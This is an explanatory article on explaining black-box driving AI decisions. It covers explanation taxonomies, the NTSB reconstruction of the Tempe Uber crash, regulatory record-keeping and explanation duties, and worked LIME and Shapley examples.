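# Explaining black-box AI decisions in automated driving: local and global, model-specific and model-agnostic explanations

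## What does it mean to explain a decision made by a black-box driving system?

An automated vehicle uses sensors and software to do some or all of the driving. Neural networks increasingly choose its speed and path. These programs learn from recorded or simulated examples of driving instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. Researchers call such a model a black box because people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot work out the reasons for a particular choice from the millions of learned numbers inside it. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to recover those reasons.

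Suppose a car of this kind changes lanes when its occupants can see nothing in the way. The occupants will want to know why, and so will the engineers who built the car and, if the manoeuvre causes an accident, an investigator. They will not all want the same explanation.

Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, showed 17 people six half-minute videos filmed through a windscreen, told them that the car was driving itself, and let them type questions to it. After a clip in which the car suddenly changed lanes, one participant typed, "Why did you go into the center lane?" The answer was that the car was trying to avoid a collision with the vehicle behind. The participant then asked whether that vehicle had been too close, whether it had hit the car, why the car had expected it to, and whether the right lane would have worked instead.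 Participants asked more than 300 questions in total. Of these, 23.9% concerned the aftermath of a bad outcome, such as injuries, damage or what the car would do next. Another 23.3% were about what the car can do and how it works in general, and in 18.5% the participants contested what it had done.

An engineer looking at the same lane change wants to find faults to fix, and so needs to know whether the sensors detected a vehicle behind, how far away the software placed it, and whether the car would do the same in the rain. Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, expect that a simple explanation may satisfy a user with little technical background, while an engineer needs enough detail to debug the system.

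An investigator has to establish a sequence of events. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving in an estimated 2.9 million vehicles. Tesla classes the system as Level 2 on SAE International's scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), which means the driver must supervise at all times. Some of the incidents NHTSA (2025) described when it opened the case appeared to involve lane changes into an opposing lane "with little notice to a driver or opportunity to intervene". Two months later, in a letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2025) requested a timeline for each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation. Tesla was to set out what the system perceived and whether that perception was correct, what manoeuvre it planned and into which lane, what it showed the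 driver, which faults occurred, and what the driver did with the wheel and pedals.

Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* that car users will not spend long on an explanation, so they need a short, direct one, whereas courts and regulators employ experts who will study it at length and want it to be exhaustive.

### From sensors to steering

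Software for automated driving has traditionally split the work into stages. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) describes three. Perception turns the readings of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a description of the surroundings: lanes, signs, other road users, and the car's own position among them. Planning and prediction uses that description to forecast where the other road users will go and to decide how the car will drive. A component called the planner picks a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and works out a trajectory, which is the sequence of positions and speeds the car will follow over the next few seconds. Control then converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking.

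The puzzling lane change could have begun at any of these stages. Perception may have detected a vehicle that was not there. Prediction may have predicted that a real vehicle would speed up when it was slowing down. The planner may have chosen the centre lane to prepare for a later turn, or the controller may have followed a good trajectory badly. When the stages are separate modules, an engineer has a fair chance of finding the cause, because each module passes the next one something a person can read, such as a list of detected objects or a planned path.

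That chance shrinks in an end-to-end system, where one neural network learns to turn sensor data into a trajectory or driving commands. Zablocki and colleagues trace the shift to such networks from modular cars like Stanley, which completed a 142-mile desert race in 2005. In modular designs, engineers chose the intermediate descriptions by hand, with no proof that they suited the task, and an error in one module spread to the next. A single network avoids some of these problems, but it perceives, reasons and decides all at once. Zablocki and colleagues observe that when an explanation method is applied to such a network, it is often unclear which of those three steps the method explains. A heat map that highlights a parked van in the camera image might mean that the network has recognised the van, or that the van is the reason the car moved over. The researchers judge that such maps mostly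 explain perception.

Driving systems described as end-to-end vary in how much of the driving task the network handles. Kuznietsov and colleagues note that many of them keep control separate, so the network handles only perception and planning.

Making each module interpretable does not explain the car's behaviour as a whole either. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes this point in arguing for a network that learns its decisions and the reasons for them together. The study by Molaei and colleagues supports it, since participants addressed the car as a single system and asked questions that spanned perception, decision-making and control. Most explanation methods deal with only one model at a time.

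### One decision, or all of them

A model's policy is the rule, usually learned, that maps every situation to a driving action. A global explanation describes how this policy works across all situations. A local explanation accounts for a single decision, such as why the car moved left given the road and traffic at that moment.

Some disputes call for a local explanation and others for a global one. In October 2026, NHTSA (2026) began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the posted limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, but this is so far only an allegation. Because it concerns the cars' general driving policy, even a good explanation of one drive past one school could not settle whether they tend to speed in these zones.

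Driving surveys use "global" and "local" in conflicting ways. In machine learning, a global explanation usually covers a model's decision-making in general, and a local explanation covers a single prediction. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) mentions this usage but defines a global explanation as one that accounts for the vehicle's entire behaviour, and a local one as accounting for a subset of that behaviour. Atakishiyev and colleagues borrow Omeiza's list of categories, but their global explanations cover all high-level decisions in a journey from the starting point to the destination, such as why the car changed its route halfway.

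The disagreement affects how explanations are classified. A complete account of how a steering network responds to lane markings is global in the machine-learning sense, because it covers every situation the network might encounter. Under Omeiza and colleagues' definition it looks local, because steering by lane markings is only part of what the vehicle does. Atakishiyev and colleagues would call an account of every high-level decision on one trip global, but it might not help anyone predict what the car will do on the next trip. From here on, we use both words in their machine-learning sense. A local explanation covers one decision by a model, and a global explanation covers how the model decides across all situations.

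An explanation can also fall between local and global. Kuznietsov and colleagues use the word "cohort" for an explanation that covers a group of cases, which for a car might be all lane changes at night.

### How much of the model a method needs

The other main distinction is how much access a method needs to the model. A model-agnostic method needs only the inputs and outputs, so it can work on any model, while a model-specific method needs the internals. The two distinctions are independent, so there are four combinations. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, a 2025 review, lists all four methods in the table below and sorts them by scope in the same way.

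| | Model-agnostic (inputs and outputs only) | Model-specific (needs the internals) |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** (one decision) | LIME: change the situation slightly many times, record the model's outputs, and fit a simple model to them that holds near this one case | Grad-CAM: use gradients inside the network to mark the regions of a camera image that contributed most to this output |
| **Global** (all situations) | Global surrogate: train a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to imitate the planner over a wide range of situations | TCAV: use the network's internal activations to measure how strongly a human category, such as "cyclist", influences its outputs over many examples |

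Like LIME, SHAP is a well-known local, model-agnostic method. It divides the credit for an output among the input features using Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders in which features can be added.

Driving research has covered these types of explanation unevenly. In 2021, Omeiza and colleagues found that both model-agnostic and global explanations were rare in the driving literature. The same year, Zablocki and colleagues included a row in their overview for translating an entire driving network into a readable model, but had no entries for it. A single method can give both local and global explanations. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) presents a model-agnostic technique that extracts the apparent motives behind a car's general driving and its specific decisions, without access to the internal model.

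Access to a model is a matter of degree, although the two columns present it as all or nothing. At the lowest level, a person can feed the model situations and see what it does. Counterfactual explanations, which identify a small change to the situation that would have changed the decision, can work with this access alone. Zablocki and colleagues consider this valuable for carmakers, who may lose a competitive advantage if they have to disclose a model or its training data. Even the lowest level requires someone to run the model again on altered inputs, so an investigator who has only the recording of one drive has less than model-agnostic access.

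Some explanation methods need access to a network's internals, such as its gradients and activations. A gradient measures how much the output would shift if an input, or a value inside the network, changed by a tiny amount. Activations are each layer's outputs for a particular image. VisualBackProp, which Bojarski and colleagues developed for driving networks, combines activations from late layers, which carry task-relevant information but locate it only coarsely, with sharper activations from early layers to pick out the pixels that matter to the output. Retraining the network requires the most access. One test of heat maps, known as Remove and Retrain, hides the pixels that a method rates as most important, retrains the network from scratch without them, and checks whether its performance drops. CW-Net, which makes a planner decide through human-readable concepts, also requires retraining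 part of the network.

*Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, states that model-agnostic methods by definition have no access to a model's weights or structure. Any method that uses them is therefore model-specific, including gradient methods that work on almost any neural network. *Transparent AI* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that model-specific techniques are generally more precise and model-agnostic ones more widely usable. This is plausible, but greater access makes a truer explanation possible without guaranteeing it, so researchers still have to check each method on the model in question.

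### Built in or added afterwards, true or merely convincing

A post hoc explanation is made for a finished model that was not designed to be understandable. The alternative is to design the model so that its own workings can serve as the explanation, as with a short decision tree or a planner that has to use named concepts as an intermediate step. Many papers call this approach interpretable by design, intrinsic or ante-hoc.

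Post hoc methods leave the model unchanged, so the car drives as well as before. Built-in explanations require engineers to know the domain well enough to choose meaningful building blocks, and in their review, Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that many of the people concerned lack the expertise to analyse the result. Whether a readable model must perform worse is disputed, and they mention the view that no such trade-off exists.

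An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the decision, and plausible if it convinces a person, whether or not it is faithful. Zablocki and colleagues argue that explanations drawn from a transparent model are faithful by design, which is the reason to use such a model despite its drawbacks. A post hoc explanation is not guaranteed to be faithful, and its makers may even have tuned it to persuade.

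The lane-change conversation from the study by Molaei and colleagues shows that an answer can have one of the two properties without the other. The videos came from a large American study of ordinary people driving, and a member of the research team, not an automated car, typed the replies from written notes about each clip. The reply "I was trying not to get hit by the vehicle behind me" is relevant and short, and it may be correct about the traffic, but it cannot be faithful to a planner's reasoning because there was no planner. The participant could not have known this from the wording, and an answer generated for a real automated car could have the same defect.

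Researchers who test explanations by asking people to rate them risk selecting the most persuasive method over the most faithful one. Faithfulness alone is not enough either. A printout of every number in the network and every calculation it performed would be a completely faithful account of the lane change, but no one could use it. Zablocki and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Gilpin and colleagues, describe explanation as a trade-off between how well people can understand an account and how completely it describes the model's workings.

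An explanation built into a model is not always faithful to how the model made its decision. Some networks produce a sentence of justification with each driving decision, as do driving VLAs (vision-language-action models), which routinely turn camera images into both text and a trajectory. Kuznietsov and colleagues caution that such an additional output may not match the causal chain that led to the decision. They use a separate term, justifiability, for being able to show why a decision was good without showing how the system reached it. Much of what people accept as an explanation of driving, from humans as well as cars, is probably justification in this sense.

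### Why, why not and what if

Explanations also differ by the question they answer. Omeiza and colleagues list three causal questions someone might ask a car. The answer to "Why did you do X?" gives the factors behind what happened. "Why did you not do Y?" is contrastive, comparing the decision with an alternative. "What would you do if Z?" is counterfactual and concerns a situation that did not occur. They also include a non-causal question, "What are you doing?", which needs only a description.

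A contrastive question has a different answer for each alternative. In the exchange about the centre lane, the car did not stay where it was because of the vehicle behind, but that does not explain why it chose the centre lane over the right lane. The participant had to ask again to learn that another car was approaching on the right. An explanation method that ranks inputs by importance, with no alternative specified, may put both vehicles near the top and leave the person to work out which one ruled out which lane.

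People sometimes leave the contrast implicit. Molaei and colleagues report that their participants mostly asked "why", "what" and "how", and much less often "why not" or "what if". But "Why did you advance when there was a car in front of us?" implies the alternative of waiting, and the researchers interpret such challenges as a wish for contrastive explanations. Counting only explicit "why not" and "what if" questions would therefore understate the demand for these explanations. Participants also asked an average of three or four follow-up questions for each main one, which a single fixed message on a screen could not have answered.

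In a what-if question, a person specifies a change to the scene, such as the vehicle behind being ten metres further back, and asks what the car would have done. A counterfactual explanation starts from a different outcome, such as the car staying in its lane, and identifies the smallest change that would have produced it. An engineer can answer a what-if question by running the model once on the altered scene, but finding the smallest change requires a search. Several changes may work equally well, which Zablocki and colleagues regard as a potential weakness because two counterfactual explanations of the same decision can contradict each other.

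### Three levels of explanation

Even a correct answer to a well-formed question can be about the wrong part of the car or reach the driver too late, so it helps to separate three levels.

The system level covers what the whole vehicle did, including which component decided. Several items in NHTSA's letter to Tesla concern this level: which automation system was engaged, whether any part of it had a fault, and whether the driver steered, braked or accelerated. If the driver caused the lane change by nudging the wheel, analyzing the planner won't explain it. How much an outsider can establish at this level depends on event recorders and on legal duties to keep and share their data.

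A process-level explanation describes how the deciding model got from its inputs to its output. The timeline that NHTSA requested covers the inputs (the signals and lane markings the system perceived) and the output (the planned movement and target lane), but it does not by itself show how the model got from one to the other. For that, the regulator asked Tesla separately for causal and contributing factors. LIME, Grad-CAM and the other methods in the table work mainly at the process level.

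The interface level concerns what a person sees or hears, in what form and when. NHTSA asked how the system indicated its planned manoeuvre to the driver, how long before the violation the first alert came, and what each alert looked like from the driver's seat. An explanation that is right about the component and faithful to the model does not help a supervising driver if it appears after the car has crossed the line. Ultimately, a good explanation at this level should improve the person's mental model, their working idea of how the car behaves and why, so that they can better anticipate the next lane change.

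This three-part wording is convenient but not standard in the field. Kuznietsov and colleagues sort explanations by stage, mode, scope and medium, among other things, and their "medium" comes close to the interface level. Zablocki and colleagues divide the driving task into perception, reasoning and decision, all of which fall mostly within the process level. Even the word "explainability" has no settled definition, and *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) compares existing definitions and proposes a unified set. The International Organization for Standardization published a technical specification on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254, in September 2025, but it covers machine learning and AI systems in general rather than driving specifically.

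Research on driver displays uses its own terms for explanations. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) separates perception-level explanations, which show what the system currently detects, from decision-level explanations, which relate to how it will use those detections in a manoeuvre. It ties both to levels of the driver's situation awareness. "Level 1" in this sense means knowing what is on the road, unlike the automotive engineer's "Level 1", which means a car that can help with either steering or speed.

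## Which part of the vehicle made the decision, and what record is left of it?

When an automated car brakes hard, the command may have come from the planner, an emergency braking system that the manufacturer fitted separately, a fixed rule that overrides the planner, or a person pressing the brake pedal. In a test of CW-Net with a cyclist, a backup system stopped the car, so even a perfect account of the planner would not have explained the stop.

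To find out why a vehicle braked, an investigator works backwards from the brakes. The first step is to establish whether the driver, the automated system or the emergency system sent the command. If it was the automated system, the investigator checks whether the planned trajectory included braking or the controller departed from the plan. If the plan included braking, the investigator checks which objects and predicted movements the planner was responding to, and whether they were really there. A lane change can be investigated the same way, starting from the steering. Each step requires a record of what one component passed to the next, so the investigator can trace the decision back only as far as the first missing record.

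A car's failure to act is harder to trace than an action, because there is no command to start from. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much investigators can learn about such a failure from good records.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system, and an employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

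Uber's system worked in stages. Lidar, radar and cameras detected objects, and the software labelled each one a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted where the object would go from its past positions and an assumed goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, would normally carry on along that lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the system changed its motion plan. At the investigators' request, Uber played back the recorded data, and the NTSB compiled a timeline from it. These are the main entries:

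| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label given to the woman | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and left lane | None |
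| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Steering plan no longer possible; starts to withhold braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
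| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The system first detected the woman when she was about 350 feet away, and it tracked her until the car hit her. Its predictions went wrong because it was designed to stop using an object's past positions whenever the object's label changed. Without those positions it could not calculate her direction, so it treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough to build a new history, the system predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane would follow that lane. Neither prediction allowed for a person walking across the road. The system could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it continuously labelled them a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label.

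With 1.2 seconds left, the system detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system held back its braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told investigators it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when this second began. When it ended, the system would brake up to its limits only if doing so could prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, without braking hard to make the impact less severe.

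Removing the one-second delay alone would not have prevented the crash. At the permitted rate, braking needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, and the car had 1.2. An engineer who examined only the object-labelling software might have learned why the labels kept changing, but would have missed the rules that let a labelling problem lead to a collision at 39 mph.

The table also shows that the car lost more than 5 mph before the impact. It had begun slowing for a right turn at the next junction, under a plan it had made 3.6 seconds before the impact. Without a log of the motion plan, an investigator could easily have mistaken the slowing for a late reaction to the woman.

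### What the logs could not explain

A slight communication delay left it unclear whether the gradual slowdown began before the operator took the wheel. A larger gap is that the logs contained each label but not the reason for it. In one passage, the NTSB writes that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing outside a crosswalk and its design did not account for jaywalkers. In another, it attributes the failure to the general difficulty of identifying objects. The NTSB does not identify in either passage what in the sensor data led to "bicycle" at one moment and "other" at the next. Identifying this would take a process-level explanation of the classifier.

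Investigators also had records of the operator's actions. She told them that just before the crash she had been interacting with the system through its operator tablet. The tablet's data showed no such interaction, and her account with a video service had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. A camera inside the car showed her looking down for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and linked several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture. People's accounts of their own actions can be unfaithful too, but the investigators could check the operator's account against independent records.

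The recorded data also helped engineers test whether other systems would have prevented the crash. Whenever Uber's system was driving, Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking were off. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its own systems on. In the simulations, the car avoided her 17 times and hit her at less than 10 mph the other three times. Uber replayed the scene with software from September 2018, which recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

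Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But a track test by Thatcham Research in the UK supports Volvo's finding. In that test, a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

Uber later kept Volvo's systems active and worked with Volvo on whether Uber's system or Volvo's should take priority when both ordered emergency braking. The NTSB concluded that this extra layer reduced the risk of testing. Because either system could brake the car, an investigator of a later incident would need a record of which one had priority before explaining why the car braked.

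### Modular and end-to-end designs

The NTSB could trace the failure because Uber's software produced labels, predicted paths and motion plans at separate stages, and stored them. An end-to-end network might have produced only a trajectory. An investigator could then have seen that the car planned to drive through the place where the woman was walking. The trajectory would not have shown whether the network had failed to detect her, mistaken her for a stationary object or expected her to stay in the next lane, and each of these faults needs a different repair.

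Engineers can recover some of this information by training an end-to-end network to output a list of detected objects alongside its trajectory. The list is useful evidence, but like a written justification, it may not reflect what the network relied on to choose the trajectory.

Modular logs are only as detailed as the interfaces the engineers chose, and a fault can lie in how the modules combine. In Tempe, the prediction and braking stages worked as designed, but on wrong labels, so checking either one against its specification would have found no fault.

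With an end-to-end network, an engineer who has the complete inputs and the exact software version can rerun the whole decision, then alter the scene to see what changes the trajectory. The rerun doesn't include any fixed rule or emergency brake that acts after the network, so investigators still have to establish which component acted, whichever design the car uses.

### A pattern of unlawful manoeuvres

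The NTSB investigated one crash with a cooperative company, while NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving covers incidents in many privately owned cars. When NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2025, it counted 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires. They involved 23 injuries and no deaths. In six of the crash reports, a car entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles.

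At least some of these cars seem to have stopped completely before driving through the red light. Such a car may have misread the signal or followed one meant for another lane, or its planner may have gone ahead despite a correct reading. Video from the street cannot show which of these happened. NHTSA said it would assess whether the system can detect traffic signals, display them to the driver and respond to them. If the screen showed a green light when the real one was red, that suggests a perception error, while a correctly displayed red light suggests a planning error. This inference is reliable only if the planner and the screen use the same information.

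Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which led NHTSA to think that the problem might be repeatable. Engineers can return to the junction and test the car there to gather evidence that a crash log cannot provide. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to address the issue at that junction, but a local fix does not show whether the same fault exists elsewhere. To find out, investigators need an explanation of the original behaviour as well as evidence that it has stopped. In December 2025, NHTSA followed up with the information request described earlier.

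### What event recorders store

An event data recorder saves a short stretch of data about a car's movements and safety equipment around a crash. In the Tempe car, Volvo's factory-fitted modules kept between 8 and 15 seconds of data each. Investigators could check Uber's measurements of the car's motion against those from the modules, and the two matched. The modules held no data on the operation of Volvo's driver assistance because it was off. Even a simple record like this needs interpretation. One module registered a possible departure from the road 1.7 seconds after the impact, and the NTSB concluded from the timing that the car's second contact with the woman had triggered it.

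Automated cars need a record of who or what was driving, which a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) provides. According to *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, such a system helps investigators work out who was responsible for driving at the time of an incident. Investigators can also check whether the car followed the correct procedure when it had to bring itself to a safe state, and when it braked or signalled to other road users. These records describe the behaviour of the system as a whole, so they don't explain why it braked when it did.

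In June 2026 a UN body adopted global rules for automated driving that require vehicles to carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) (UN News, 2026). The drafters were still adjusting the recording specifications that month, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Another document listed there contains a proposal to require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it.

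In Tempe, a seven-second window would have covered everything from the first detection onwards. But images alone would have given a false impression of the crash. The woman becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before the impact, by which time the system had been detecting her for more than three seconds. NTSB investigators who visited the site at night also found visibility considerably better than it appeared in the video.

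If only a collision triggers a recorder to save data, a car can run a red light at an empty junction and leave investigators nothing to examine. TRL describes the challenge as defining a set of data that covers near misses and emergency manoeuvres as well as collisions.

CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, warns in its statement *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that keeping non-essential data could raise cloud storage costs and overcomplicate vehicles. This objection is reasonable for raw sensor data, which takes up a lot of space. It is weaker for labels, predicted paths and motion plans, which are compact and provided most of the explanation for the Tempe crash.

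### Explaining the outcome and explaining the governance

Even a complete set of logs would not explain why a company built its car to behave as it did. In its guidance *What goes into an explanation?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes two kinds of explanation. An outcome-based explanation gives the reasoning behind a particular decision in plain language. A process-based explanation shows that the organisation followed good governance when it designed and used the system. It covers the organisation's conduct, unlike a process-level explanation, which describes how a model works.

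An outcome-based explanation of the Tempe crash would be that the software repeatedly lost track of the woman's direction, recognised the danger late and then withheld braking. A process-based one would cover why Uber accepted this design and what checks it had, which no method for explaining a neural network could have uncovered. The NTSB found that the group had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators trained for jaywalkers and met them on the road, yet the software did not treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a likely goal for a pedestrian. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed the videos from inside the cars.

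The two kinds of explanation cannot replace each other. A company may document its safety work carefully and still be unable to say why its car changed lanes, and a faithful account of the lane change would not show whether anyone had tested the software properly.

The ICO also advises organisations that use black-box models to document why they chose such a model, and to acknowledge that explanation tools will not give a full picture of it. They should record each update and how it affects the model's outputs. Update records are especially useful after a crash, since rerunning a decision requires the software that made it. Uber's replay used a version about six months newer than the one in the crash car, so it showed that the revised system would have braked, but not why the original had mislabelled the woman.

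### Which laws require records, and which require reasons

The UN rules mainly require records and process-based explanations. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report how it performs on the road. According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the working group behind the rules said that the rules rely on these measures more than on fixed tests with pass marks. The rules also rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. These obligations serve the authorities and don't entitle passengers to know why the car changed lanes.

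The rules were not yet binding in early December 2026. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the Secretary-General received the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185, on 28 July. Countries have six months from the notice to object, so the period cannot end before late January 2027. The regulation covers automated driving systems but not Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving. According to meeting notes on GlobalAutoRegs, experts working on ordinary event recorders were discussing data from some driver assistance systems in 2026. Their work could eventually narrow this gap.

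The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. It is in force, and the current version dates from March 2026. The EU AI Act affects vehicles mostly through rules like these. As adopted in 2024, its Article 2(2) exempts AI safety components in vehicles under EU type-approval law from nearly all of the Act's direct obligations. But Articles 107 and 109 require the Commission to take the Act's standards for high-risk AI, including automatic logging and transparency, into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The Act may therefore lead to better records in cars without directly requiring them. Its right to an explanation of individual decisions, in Article 86, applies only to listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, which do not include driving.

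In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to require companies to collect and share data about authorised vehicles. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame, and companies have a duty to cooperate with these inspectors. Many details depend on further regulations, and the government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

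The clearest legal duty to give reasons to an individual comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision that uses their personal data, is based solely on automated processing, and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lane change probably does not qualify. Someone injured by a car could point to a significant effect, but would also have to show that the car had processed their personal data to make a decision about them. The right applies more naturally to an insurer that automatically sets a driver's premium from data the car has collected.

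The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted the phrase in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The credit agency later gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. The referring Austrian court saw clear signs that this information did not match the facts.

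The CJEU ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. In the terms used here, the explanation has to be faithful as well as understandable. A company has to explain even a complex system, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must still give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A similar arrangement could suit carmakers that are reluctant to publish how a planner works, although this judgment does not require it.

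The CJEU also suggested that the Austrian court could find it a sufficient explanation to tell the woman to what extent a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation.

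## How can one decision be explained without looking inside the model?

An engineer can produce a counterfactual explanation, like the one suggested in the Austrian credit case, without looking inside the planner. The engineer changes the inputs, runs the planner again and compares the outputs. Local, model-agnostic methods all build on this procedure, but they can give different answers about the same decision, as the following invented example shows.

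Suppose a car is travelling 19 km/h above the speed limit. The surrounding traffic is fast (F), another car is tailgating it (T), and a parked lorry hides the speed limit sign (S). An engineer reruns the planner in a simulator with every combination of these factors and records how far above the limit it drives:

| Factors present | None | F | T | S | F, T | F, S | T, S | F, T, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
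| Excess speed (km/h) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 4 | 19 |

The factors interact. A tailgater has no effect alone, but it adds 4 km/h in fast traffic, and 7 km/h if the sign is also hidden. One number per factor cannot reproduce all eight results, so every method that gives such numbers simplifies the results.

### Fitting a simple model around one scene

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME describes a scene as a list of parts that a person can recognise, each either present (1) or absent (0). To fit its simple model, it uses variants of the scene with parts removed at random, and gives more weight to those that resemble the original. The explanation is the simple model *g* that minimises

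$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here *f* is the planner, *x* is the original scene, *z* is a variant, and *z′* is the variant's list of ones and zeros. The weight π shrinks as the distance *D* between the variant and the original grows, and σ controls how quickly. The penalty Ω keeps *g* short enough to read. For *g*, Ribeiro and colleagues used a weighted sum with a fixed maximum number of terms.

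The speeding example has only eight variants, so there is no need to sample. If a variant's weight halves with each factor removed, the best fit is

$$\text{excess speed} \approx -4.4 + 11.3F + 4.0T + 6.7S$$

A passenger would learn that the fast traffic mattered most, then the hidden sign, then the tailgater. The order is the same in both cases below, but the coefficients depend on σ. If all eight variants count equally, the coefficients are about 9.8 for F, 5.8 for S and 2.8 for T. If only the closest variants count, they are 15, 9 and 7.

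For the original scene, the fitted sum gives 17.6 km/h instead of 19. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well *g* fits the variants and showing the user the result. Here, that would warn the user that the factors interact. They also acknowledge that the chosen parts may not capture what the model responds to. For example, removing patches one by one from a sepia-toned photograph will not show why a model labels it "retro". Fog could cause the same problem in driving because it affects the whole image.

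### Dividing up the excess speed

Another approach is to divide the 19 km/h among the three factors using Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide what players in a game earn together. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the method with a parliament of 100 seats, where two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties can pass a vote together and none can do so alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third, despite their different sizes.

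For a factor *i*, the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all *n* factors, *C* is a set of factors already present, and *v(C)* is the planner's output when only those are present. The bracket is what factor *i* adds to them. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in *C* come before *i*. With three factors there are six orders:

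| Order of arrival | F adds | T adds | S adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, T, S | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| F, S, T | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| T, F, S | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| T, S, F | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| S, F, T | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| S, T, F | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **10** | **3** | **6** |

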